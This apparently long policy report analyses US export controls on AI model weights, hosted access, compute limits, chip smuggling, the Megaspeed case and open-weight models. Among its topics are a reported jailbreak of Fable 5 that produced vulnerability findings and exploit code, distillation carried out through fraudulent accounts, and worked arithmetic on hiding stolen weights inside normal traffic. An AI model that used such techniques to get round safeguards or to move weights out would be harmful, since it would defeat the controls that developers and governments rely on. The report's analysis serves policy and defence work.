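time = 10^12 ÷ (1.25 × 10^9) = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

At 16 bits per weight, the copy takes 27 minutes. The one-terabyte file takes about 22 hours over a home connection of 100 megabits per second, which is not much of an obstacle to a thief willing to wait.

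Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model's weights, so prosecuting the thief does not undo the harm. Protection has to be in place before the theft, and much of it consists of slowing any transfer of the weights enough for someone to notice.

### What sites abroad had to do

The security conditions of the 2025 framework are in paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of supplement no. 10 to part 748 of the export regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote them for data-center operators it approved in advance and also applied them to facilities that received weights under License Exception AIA.

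Paragraph 14 covers the building and its general security. The site had to meet the FedRAMP High requirements, including annual outside audits, plus nine more controls from the federal catalog that FedRAMP uses. The operator had to treat weights and unpublished training methods as being in the highest category for confidentiality, integrity and availability. It also needed ways to detect tampering and to prevent the seizure of chips. The server area could not have windows, and the site needed either a 24-hour guard patrol or intrusion detection with a 15-minute response time.

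Under paragraph 18, operators had to vet anyone with unescorted access and exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a country of concern. Someone who had worked for a private company headquartered in such a country could still get access after further checks. Operators also had to run a program to detect employees who might steal or leak.

Paragraph 15 contains the rules specific to weights. The operator had to store the weights on machines that no other organization used. For every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, it had to determine how fast the interface needed to send out data to do its job, and cap the rate there. If the permitted rate was high enough for someone to extract the whole model within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow programming interface, such as one for querying or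 fine-tuning the model.

For the one-terabyte model, the six-month line works out as follows:

10^12 bytes ÷ 15,768,000 seconds = about 63,000 bytes per second

A limit of about 64 kilobytes per second is roughly one twenty-thousandth of the speed of the 10-gigabit link. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so a site that sends customers more than about 16,000 tokens per second exceeds the limit through normal use. At a million tokens per second, it sends four megabytes per second, and a thief who could hide pieces of the weights in 1% of that traffic would have a whole one-terabyte model in about 290 days. Rate limits therefore protect a storage system with little outgoing traffic very well and a busy public service much less well, so BIS was right to require a review of the interface too.

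An operator that broke the conditions could lose its approved status and its access to chips, which is a serious penalty for a company whose business is renting them out. But an assessor can confirm only that the required measures are in place, not that they would stop a foreign intelligence service.

### How well developers guard their weights

The usual standard for judging how well weights are protected is *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in May 2024 by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research institute. It describes 38 ways to attack a developer and defines five levels of security, from one that stops amateurs to one that withstands top-priority operations by the most capable states. It advises developers to keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access to them and harden the interfaces to the model. BIS's conditions were similar.

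Developers have since tightened their security, though the public evidence comes mostly from the companies themselves. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security measures, including limits on the data that could leave the systems holding its weights and a requirement that two people authorize certain access. It did not claim that it could stop state programs aimed specifically at the company or the most sophisticated of its own insiders. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's judgment that the highest security level was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community.

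Anthropic voluntarily adopted something close to the weight-specific rules in paragraph 15 four months after BIS issued them. Enforcing the framework would mainly have raised security standards at less careful companies and at foreign sites that host other companies' models. That would have been useful against criminals, but neither Anthropic's measures nor BIS's conditions offer much assurance against China's intelligence services, the adversary BIS worried about most.

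### Distillation

A foreign developer can also gain from an American model without access to its weights, through distillation. The developer asks the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model has different weights and is usually weaker than the original, but it picks up some of the original's skills for a fraction of the cost.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June order, notes that Anthropic has often warned of foreign laboratories doing this. In its most detailed accusation, in February 2026, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, which it does not sell in China. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.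 The same month, OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that people linked to DeepSeek had got around its access restrictions by routing requests through third parties.

Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, patterns in the requests and information from other companies. It did not release the records, so outsiders cannot check who ran the accounts. The three companies did not immediately respond to news organizations' requests for comment. Critics said Anthropic was in a poor position to complain because it had agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

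The numbers help in judging how much such campaigns could achieve. If an exchange yields 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges produce 32 billion tokens, which would cost about $480,000 at $15 per million. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on all of it takes:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (32 × 10^9) = about 7.1 × 10^21 operations

That is about 0.2% of the operations in DeepSeek-V3's original training run. A cluster at the threshold in section 744.24 would finish in under seven hours. Distillation on this scale cannot replace the original training, because the developer needs a capable model to start from, but it could improve that model at particular tasks, such as writing software, with little compute. DeepSeek's alleged share, 300 million tokens, is too small to explain much of the general quality of its models, although a small set of well-chosen answers can still be useful.

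ECCN 4E091 would not have prevented any of this. Its rule on data from other models only helped determine whether the finished weights needed an export license, and did not stop anyone from querying those models. To prevent such querying, a government has to control access to the running model, as the Commerce Department attempted in June 2026.

### The June 2026 order

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organizations in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive cybersecurity.

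Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cites press reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told US officials about the problem, and that senior officials then told Anthropic that the National Security Agency had verified it. Gizmodo mentions another reported concern, that entities connected to China had already had access to Mythos.

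The Commerce Department sent its letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, on Friday, June 12. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a license for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the two models, including to any foreign person anywhere. That covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Just Security noted that Commerce usually sends such letters to restrict dealings with particular buyers, so an order covering the whole world was unprecedented.

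Anthropic shut both models down for everyone, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It later reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested could write the same exploit. Both accounts could be accurate but incomplete, since the National Security Agency may have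 confirmed that the jailbreak worked without showing that it gave an attacker anything new. The public cannot settle the question because the evidence comes from two parties with a stake in the answer.

Access returned in stages. On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was back online the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and quicker warning of significant jailbreaks. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government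 standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as a fragile truce.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Commerce could restrict foreign users under export law only if giving them access to the model counted as an export. Its letter relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also relied on section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, under which BIS can tell a company that it needs a license because an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using a provision about particular countries to restrict every foreigner.

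The harder problem for Commerce is that the deemed-export rule applies only when a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet never sees its weights, design or source code. BIS's older opinions on remote computing, including one from 2011 that Mayer Brown cites, support the same reading. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, also supports it, because the bill would have been largely unnecessary if BIS already had the power to control remote access.

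Commerce could answer that distillation blurs the distinction, because a user with enough of a model's answers can rebuild part of its knowledge. The essay rejects this argument by comparing models to ordinary software. An engineer can, with effort, reconstruct something like a finished program's source code, yet export law does not treat showing the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is good, but it concerns only foreigners in the United States and is of little help with users abroad.

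A different argument is that each answer a model gives is the export. The regulations control information needed to develop or use certain items, whoever or whatever produces it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* concludes that existing law covers such answers and that the company running the model is probably the exporter. The Law Reform Institute put plain questions, without jailbreaks, to models from four American developers. An expert on arms export rules judged that every model produced information in at least one category that the rules probably control. Nobody built anything to check that the information was correct.

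This theory avoids the dispute over "release", since the user plainly receives the answer. But it supports controlling only particular dangerous answers, whereas Commerce restricted the models as a whole. A French student who wanted help with an essay lost access along with any foreign hacker. Rozenshtein observes that to defend such a broad ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably distinguish the student from the hacker.

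Even the letter's scope was uncertain. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, called it "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo. On his reading, Anthropic may have had no legal duty to withdraw its models from the public, although few companies would defy the government to test that.

ECCN 4E091, the control on model weights, was still in the regulations that June, although both Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay say the 2025 framework had already been rescinded. The control would not have helped Commerce, because customers never receive the weights and the exemption for permanent employees covered most of Anthropic's foreign staff.

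No court ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's lawyers at Spencer Fane, confirms that the company dropped the case after access returned.

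### Deciding who may log in

Access is easier to control than weights in one respect, because a developer can withdraw it. If the government later learns that a customer is dangerous, it can still stop that customer's access, but it can't take back the answers already given.

Enforcement is difficult because a developer cannot easily tell permitted users from barred ones. The June order allowed a French citizen with a US green card to use Fable 5 in Texas, but not a French student without one. The developer sees an email address, a payment card and an internet address, none of which shows citizenship or immigration status, and a determined user can disguise all three. If Anthropic's account of the distillation campaigns is accurate, people already did so thousands of times to get around its existing restrictions. Requiring passports, as banks often do, would help, but it would take months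 to introduce for a service with hundreds of millions of users, and it would not stop an American from submitting questions for a barred user.

A list of approved organizations worked in June. Mythos 5, the version with weaker safeguards, came back for selected American organizations several days before Fable 5 did, because the government could decide whom to trust with it. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in the same week, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Such a list suits a specialized cybersecurity tool with few customers, but it would effectively keep a general product off the market for Americans as well as foreigners.

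Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a rule defining the models of concern by technical criteria, so that every developer knows in advance what the government will restrict. That would answer the complaint that Anthropic was singled out, but developers would still have to identify their users, and BIS would still need to establish that access is an export.

The November 2026 rule avoids that argument because it requires a license for hardware, which is plainly an export when it leaves the country. Its headquarters test is also easier to apply than a nationality test, since looking up a data center's corporate client is far simpler than establishing the nationality of a chatbot user. The rule does not settle whether using a hosted model is an export, so a developer that receives a letter like the one Anthropic received would face the same legal uncertainty.

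## Can a limit on training be enforced?

Even with a license requirement on hardware, BIS has to find out what happens to chips after an operator abroad installs them. If the United States directly forbade Chinese companies to train any model with more than 10^26 operations, officials would have to know where the chips are, who is using them, whether the work is training, and how many operations in total have been used to train a given model.

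### What a data center's records show

An operator knows how many chips it has and which account rents them. Cloud companies already meter usage for billing, as Tang and Tran (2026) point out in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank.

The bills also put a ceiling on the size of a training run. Suppose the Malaysian operator rents 2,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to the Beijing developer for 60 days. At 16-bit precision, each chip has a peak rate of about 989 trillion operations per second:

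chip-seconds = 2,000 × 60 × 86,400 = about 1.04 × 10^10

ceiling = (1.04 × 10^10) × (9.89 × 10^14) = about 1.03 × 10^25 operations

Even with 8-bit numbers, which double the ceiling, the developer cannot have performed 10^26 operations. But the operator can't tell from its bills what the developer did. In the same 60 days, the developer could have completed one training run of about 4 × 10^24 operations, completed a dozen smaller runs, or run a chatbot with many users.

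The operator has some clues that a client is training a model. During a large training run, thousands of chips exchange data constantly and pause at regular intervals to save the weights. A chatbot sends most of its traffic to the outside world and is busier at some times of day than at others. These patterns can justify questioning the client, but they are weak evidence in a legal dispute, and a client can hide the content of its work from the operator by encrypting it. Tang and Tran report that the experts in their working group were wary of monitoring workloads because it requires detailed usage data and comparisons across accounts. Most of those monitored would be lawful customers, such as academics and startups.

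The total compute used to train one model is the hardest figure to get, because a developer can train for a month in Malaysia, then copy the unfinished weights to Japan and continue there. Each operator can put an upper bound on its own share, but only the developer's training logs give the total, and a developer that wants to evade the limit has no reason to keep accurate logs.

| What officials need to know | What the operator's ordinary records show | What it takes to learn the rest |
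|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Its own inventory | Inspections, or a location check on the chip |
| Who is using them | The account holder and the source of payment | Research into owners and resellers |
| Whether the work is training | Chip-hours, power use and network traffic | The client's cooperation, or monitoring software |
| How many operations one model has received | A ceiling for this site | The client's logs from every site |

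Features on the chips themselves could help locate them. Nvidia has developed software that indicates which country a chip is in, though it apparently works only on the Blackwell generation, and Nvidia says it cannot use the software to switch a chip off. According to Tang and Tran, early versions of such checks are accurate to a few hundred miles, which is enough to distinguish Malaysia from Shanghai but not from neighboring Singapore. They think the checks would mainly help inspectors decide which chips to investigate first, such as those that turn up in an unexpected country or stop reporting. Location checks do not show whether a chip is training a model. The working group thought that techniques for verifying a chip's workload without exposing the client's data would be harder to introduce in the near term.

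### Why operations are a weakening measure

Even a perfect count of operations would become a poorer measure of what a model can do each year, partly because training methods improve. In September 2025, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-Next and reported that its base model performed about as well as Qwen3-32B, released that April, but took less than a tenth as many chip-hours to train. Alibaba was comparing its own products, and gains of that size do not happen every five months.

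Algorithmic progress may help small developers less than large ones. Earlier researchers had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested some improvements on small models and surveyed the literature on others. Together, these improvements accounted for less than a hundredfold gain. Much of the rest came from changes that help more as training runs grow, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If this pattern continues, a developer under a low cap will get better models from the same amount of computing each year, but will fall further behind developers who can train at full scale.

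Second, much of the work in training now looks like ordinary use of a model. In reinforcement learning, a model answers many questions, a program scores the answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. When the American company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used about as much computing on this stage as on pre-training.

While the model writes its answers, the chips do the same work as when they serve customers. Writing a token takes about 2 operations per weight, and learning from one takes about 6. Suppose a developer learns from a quarter of the tokens its model writes and discards the rest. For a model with N weights, each token it learns from then costs:

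writing = 4 × 2N = 8N operations

learning = 6N operations

Writing also uses the chips less efficiently. If they reach 10% of their peak rate when writing and 40% when learning, chip time is proportional to 8N ÷ 0.1 = 80N for writing and 6N ÷ 0.4 = 15N for learning. The chips therefore spend about 84% of their time writing, so an operator that checked at a random moment would most likely see a model answering questions.

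Synthetic data, meaning text that one model writes to train another, causes the same confusion. Alibaba reported in 2025 that it had used older models to write trillions of tokens for its Qwen3 series. A model with 72 billion weights performs about 1.4 × 10^23 operations to write a trillion tokens, and none of those operations adjust any weights. BIS tried to count some of this work in ECCN 4E091, but it relied on developers to report it from their own records.

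Developers can also start from a finished model. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by training DeepSeek-V3 further. It reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that this additional training took about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million used to train V3. R1 was much better than V3 at mathematics and programming. The 760 H100s that a Chinese company can rent abroad without a license could supply 147,000 chip-hours in about eight days. To apply a limit on total operations to R1, an official would have to know which model DeepSeek had started from and how much training that model had received.

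### Training at more than one site

A limit on each data center works only if a large training run has to take place in one building. Chips that train a model together must regularly combine their adjustments to the model's weights. For a model with a trillion weights, a full set of adjustments at 16 bits each comes to two terabytes. Moving that much data is quick inside a building but slow between cities, so for years developers kept each run at a single site.

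Large companies no longer have to train a model at a single site. In its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, Google wrote that it had trained the models on several groups of 8,960 chips each, running in sync across multiple data centers. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had connected new sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta with a dedicated network to train a single model across them.

Groups without private fiber-optic lines let each site train alone for a while and combine the results less often. The largest such effort on record in early 2026 was Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights that participants trained over the ordinary internet. Its developers reported using about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, the training took 4.8 × 10^23 operations, a seventh of DeepSeek-V3's total and about 1/200 of 10^26.

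So far, companies that have spread frontier training runs across several sites have owned or controlled both the sites and the lines connecting them. Officials can find those links fairly easily. In section 744.24, BIS counted linked data centers together, whereas Biden's 2023 executive order covered only clusters at a single site.

A limit is harder to enforce when a client rents clusters from several unrelated operators and links them itself, because no operator can see the others' bills. Several members of Tang and Tran's working group concluded that if a client could split a job across about ten clusters, regulators might have to set their threshold at a tenth the size of the run they want to catch.

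Under the November 2026 threshold, a client that kept every site below 12 million TPP would need at least 43 sites for a 90-day run of 10^26 operations. Nobody has publicly shown that a developer can train a frontier model efficiently that way. For a run of 10^25 operations, five sites would be enough, which is much more realistic. To detect such a run, BIS would have to rely on intelligence or on the operators discovering that they share a client.

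### Counting computing instead of training

Under section 744.24, BIS has to establish only how much computing an operator supplies and where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. It doesn't have to prove that anyone trained a model. Contracts, invoices and chip counts can establish the amount of computing, and all of these exist before a training run begins.

The cap also avoids most of the problems of counting operations. A chip generating synthetic data or answers for reinforcement learning counts toward the cap as much as one adjusting weights, whether or not the developer started from scratch. Better training methods still weaken the cap, as they would any fixed limit.

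Because the BIS rule is so simple, it also covers companies that have nothing to do with frontier models. The exemption for recommender systems is open to abuse. Developers train those systems too, often on the same chips, so a client that claims the exemption may look much like one training a language model.

Ownership is a more serious problem, even though the Bureau of Industry and Security expects companies to research who controls their customers. Suppose a Singapore company with local directors rents 2,000 chips and lets a Beijing developer use them. The company register shows the directors and shareholders, but not a private agreement about who uses the chips. The rule covers this arrangement, but an honest operator could miss it.

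The standard of "knowledge" determines who is liable. When an exporter sells the chips, the data center may have no customers yet, and the exporter cannot know about a contract the operator will sign two years later. By then, responsibility for getting a license has passed to the operator, which knows its customers' names. A foreign company therefore holds most of the evidence and would lose business by disclosing it.

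BIS can strengthen enforcement by attaching conditions to export licenses. Tang and Tran's working group considered limits on overseas data centers "quite doable" because the government can attach terms to the export, such as approved locations, screened users and records that an auditor can check. BIS can impose such terms on local operators in Malaysia and the four other countries where it now requires a license for advanced chips. It has less control over the exempt American-owned operators, because it receives only reports on them, which are due monthly according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). In Germany or Japan, an operator that denies having large Chinese clients may never apply for a license, so there may be no terms to audit.

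### The Megaspeed case

The best-documented test of US enforcement against an overseas data-center company is the case of Megaspeed International, a Singapore firm that US officials suspect of passing restricted chips to China. In a joint statement on November 16, 2026, the Commerce and Justice Departments gave an unusual amount of detail about the continuing investigation (The Straits Times, *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*, 2026).

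- 2024: the Commerce Department notices suspicious activity and opens an investigation into possible export violations.
- May 2025: its investigators ask Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- June 2025: Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. American agents and Singaporean officials inspect a Megaspeed site and interview Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later takes the lead in a criminal investigation.
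- November 23, 2026: BIS files a rule that puts Megaspeed on the Entity List, as Revell (2026), in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, reported.

The listing came 17 months after the inspection and less than two weeks after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his relationship with Alice Huang. Nvidia's board reinstated him hours before Commerce posted its decision, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). The government may have delayed the listing to protect the criminal case, but the timing suggests that public attention helped prompt it. The quickest restriction came from Nvidia, which had stopped selling to Megaspeed within about a month of the request for records.

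BIS listed six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand along with Megaspeed. Each now needs a license for anything subject to US export law, and BIS will presume denial. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion and did not state that diversion had occurred. The Entity List is a practical tool against foreign operators because BIS can act on a risk without winning a criminal case, but a listing doesn't take back chips that a company already has.

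Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it cooperated with the inspections and has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census would help settle whether any chips are missing, but it would not show who had been logging in to the ones still there.

Public evidence of chips reaching China covers less than what is suspected. Techzine's *Banned Nvidia chips shipped via Singapore to Chinese data center* (2026) summarizes documents that Bloomberg found in Chinese filings. In January 2025, a subsidiary of Shanghai Longteng, which Alice Huang founded, pledged 193 servers as security for loans. They included 22 Dell servers with H800 chips and 52 Super Micro systems with H100s and H200s, all of which require a license for export to China. An anonymous source said some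 of the servers had first gone to Aperia, another Singapore cloud company, which denies wrongdoing. The documents place the servers in a Shanghai data center with ties to Megaspeed. They do not establish that Alice Huang took part in the purchase, and she had sold her shares in Shanghai Longteng in 2017.

Such servers usually hold eight chips each, so the 74 identified ones would contain about 590 chips, or 9.4 million TPP. That is a little less than a Chinese company can now rent abroad without a license. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. Even at $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that sum would buy 240,000 chips. For a limit on training, the most important fact is who used those chips, and no public document identifies the users.

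The case also shows how much BIS depends on the operator's honesty. Singapore's government says Alice Huang was one of Megaspeed's key controllers as well as its chief executive and chairwoman. The police did not find enough evidence that she had committed offenses related to suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. They are still investigating the company and six other people. BIS cannot safely rely on an operator's account of its customers if the operator hides who controls it.

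However, the Megaspeed case is only a partial test of whether a training limit can be enforced. Before November 19, 2026, BIS's opinions allowed a data center in Singapore to rent American chips to most Chinese companies. Investigators were looking mainly for chips that had moved. If Megaspeed only rented out chips that stayed where they were, it may have broken no export rule, and section 744.24 would have given BIS a much simpler case.

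### A year of uncertainty over subsidiaries

BIS has used a headquarters test for shipments of advanced chips since November 2023, so the new rule has a precedent. But the agency created doubt about this test in May 2025 when it announced that it would not enforce the 2025 framework, which had moved the license requirement to a different part of the regulations. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, explain that exporters asked BIS whether they still needed a license to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia.

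BIS answered on May 31, 2026, more than a year later, that they did. In the same guidance, it let "bona fide operators" of data centers, a term it did not define, keep using and servicing chips they already had "until further notice". A Chinese company's subsidiary that had bought chips in Malaysia in the interim could argue that it had read the announcement in good faith, and so could the exporter. BIS's unclear statements would weaken its position in any case where it had to prove knowledge.

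### Smuggling and BIS's resources

A limit on rented computing achieves little if a company can smuggle the chips instead. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a Center for a New American Security report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because people outside the trade know so little about it. If 140,000 chips had all been H100s in one place, they would have had more than four times the computing power needed for a 90-day training run of 10^26 operations, but the smuggled chips were presumably scattered among many buyers.

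Later reports are consistent with a large trade in restricted chips. In July 2025, the Financial Times found that at least $1 billion worth of these Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. In December 2025, federal prosecutors announced a case against a network that they said had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Prosecutions on this scale probably deter some companies, but they cover only part of the trade.

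Tang and Tran warn that stricter limits on cloud access could increase smuggling, because companies that can no longer rent chips will try harder to buy them. Some may be able to buy lawfully. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the terms BIS set in January 2026 would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s, more than twice as many as the comparable chips Chinese factories were expected to make that year. An H200 has the same peak rate as an H100, so a million of them would have about 15.8 billion TPP, or 31 times what a 90-day run of 10^26 operations needs. Beijing may not allow imports on that scale, since it wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips. If it does allow them, American officials will find it much harder to check how buyers use the chips in China than in Malaysia, where the government may let inspectors in.

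BIS is a small agency for this work. Congress gave it $191 million for the 2025 fiscal year and $235 million for 2026. The reported Megaspeed deals alone are worth about 50 times its 2026 budget. BIS has roughly 600 employees, who also handle export controls on machine tools, aircraft parts, chemicals and many other goods. Grunewald and Fist found in 2025 that one BIS export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

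The November 2026 rule gives BIS more license applications to review, reports on American-owned sites to read and foreign governments to watch. Tang and Tran ask whether the intelligence agencies are now better placed than BIS to supply the detailed, timely information these controls need. The agencies may well be better at finding out who is behind a shell company in Singapore. But BIS would still have to act on what they found, and it often could not show secret evidence to the operator whose chips it wanted to cut off.

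## What open-weight releases do to each control

Even if BIS caught every smuggler and vetted every data-center client, a foreign army could still download any model that a developer published. The agency was not very worried about this in January 2025, because published models were clearly weaker than closed ones. By late 2026, the best published models were only months behind closed ones, and most of them came from China.

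### Why BIS left open models alone

In the preamble to the 2025 framework, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave three reasons for requiring no license for open weights. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones, partly because the open models' developers had used less computing power. And it concluded that "for now" the economic and social benefits of free publication outweighed the risks.

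BIS thought small research groups could use open weights to study model safety and defenses against cyberattacks. Small companies could build products that the leading developers lacked the expertise to make, and BIS noted that many of the best translation applications came from such firms. Governments could examine the models for dangers. By contrast, only the developer, companies that negotiate with it, and people who steal the weights can use those of a closed model.

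Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* instead argues that ECCN 4E091 left out open models because nobody can contain a model once it is public. That is a good reason for the general exclusion of published material, but BIS based its decision on costs and benefits. That balance can change as models improve, even though a published file will still be impossible to recall.

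The words "for now" reflected a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department agency. The agency had found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights or to rule out ever doing so. It advised the government to keep watching, and BIS promised to do so. The Trump administration at first favored openness more strongly. In August 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, suggested that the United States opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

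### The best open models in late 2026

BIS's claim about training size has probably held up. Developers of several leading open models have reported the figures needed to estimate their training operations with the framework's own formula, 6 × N × D. Most of these models use only a small part of their weights for each token, so N here is the number of weights in use:

| Open model | Released | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Operations |
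|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |

The oldest model took the most training, about eleven times as much as DeepSeek-V3, and yet the later ones are better at most tasks.

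The model that alarmed Washington in 2026 was Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. AKE Group's *China* (2026), a risk consultancy's briefing, gives its size as 2.8 trillion weights. If Moonshot kept the proportions of Kimi K2, K3 uses about 90 billion of them for each token. With twice as much training data as K2, its training would have taken:

6 × (90 × 10^9) × (31 × 10^12) = about 1.7 × 10^25 operations

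This estimate is rough, and later training to improve the model's reasoning could raise it considerably. But Moonshot would have needed about 185 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 with those proportions, twelve times what it used for K2.

The second premise has held up much less well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in November 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks, it put the average lag at about three months. The two estimates used different methods, so the actual drop may be smaller. AKE Group reports that in July 2026 independent evaluators ranked K3 third among all model families on several combined benchmarks, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Opus 4.8, a closed model. An article on the legal and security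 site Lawfare dates the release of K3's weights to July 27 and places the model within one generation of the leading American models. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* takes K3 as a sign that the gap may now be quarters rather than years.

Such rankings can overstate an open model's standing. Developers can tune a model to do well on popular tests, and American companies had stronger systems in development when K3 came out. An average also hides differences between skills, so a model that ranks third overall could be much further behind at finding software vulnerabilities, the skill the government cared about that June.

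Chinese developers now dominate open releases. According to another Lawfare article, Chinese open models accounted for less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes programmers' requests to many models, in late 2024 and about 61% among the top models in 2026. The Chinese share of all AI use is lower than 61%, because OpenRouter's users are mostly people shopping around for a model, and many large customers of OpenAI or Anthropic never go through it. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Stanford researchers Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues trace the trend partly to American policy, describing how Chinese laboratories turned to open-weight models as they scrambled to catch up after the chip controls of October 2022 and the launch of ChatGPT the following month.

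BIS's third premise, about benefits and risks, is a judgment that benchmarks can't settle. More people depend on open models than in January 2025. The city government of Rio de Janeiro, for example, published a model in June 2026 that it had built on Alibaba's Qwen. But the dangers have grown with the models' abilities, and BIS wrote "for now" about models that could do much less than K3.

### A control tied to the best open model

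BIS wanted to exempt from control any closed model weaker than the best open-weight model. A control with this exemption protects only capabilities that open models lack, so it protects less as open developers catch up.

Suppose an American developer finishes a closed model in January. If open models lag by a year, a weights control can keep that level of capability from foreign governments until the following January. If they lag by three months, it can do so only until April. Under a 1995 executive order, federal agencies have up to 90 days to resolve a license application or pass it to the president, so an Indian company that applied for the weights in January might get an answer just as an equally good model became free to download in April.

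A short lag between closed and open models also reduces how much protection closed weights need. BIS required tighter limits on any interface through which someone could extract a whole model in less than six months. If open models catch up in three months, a thief who needs six will end up with a model worse than those available for free.

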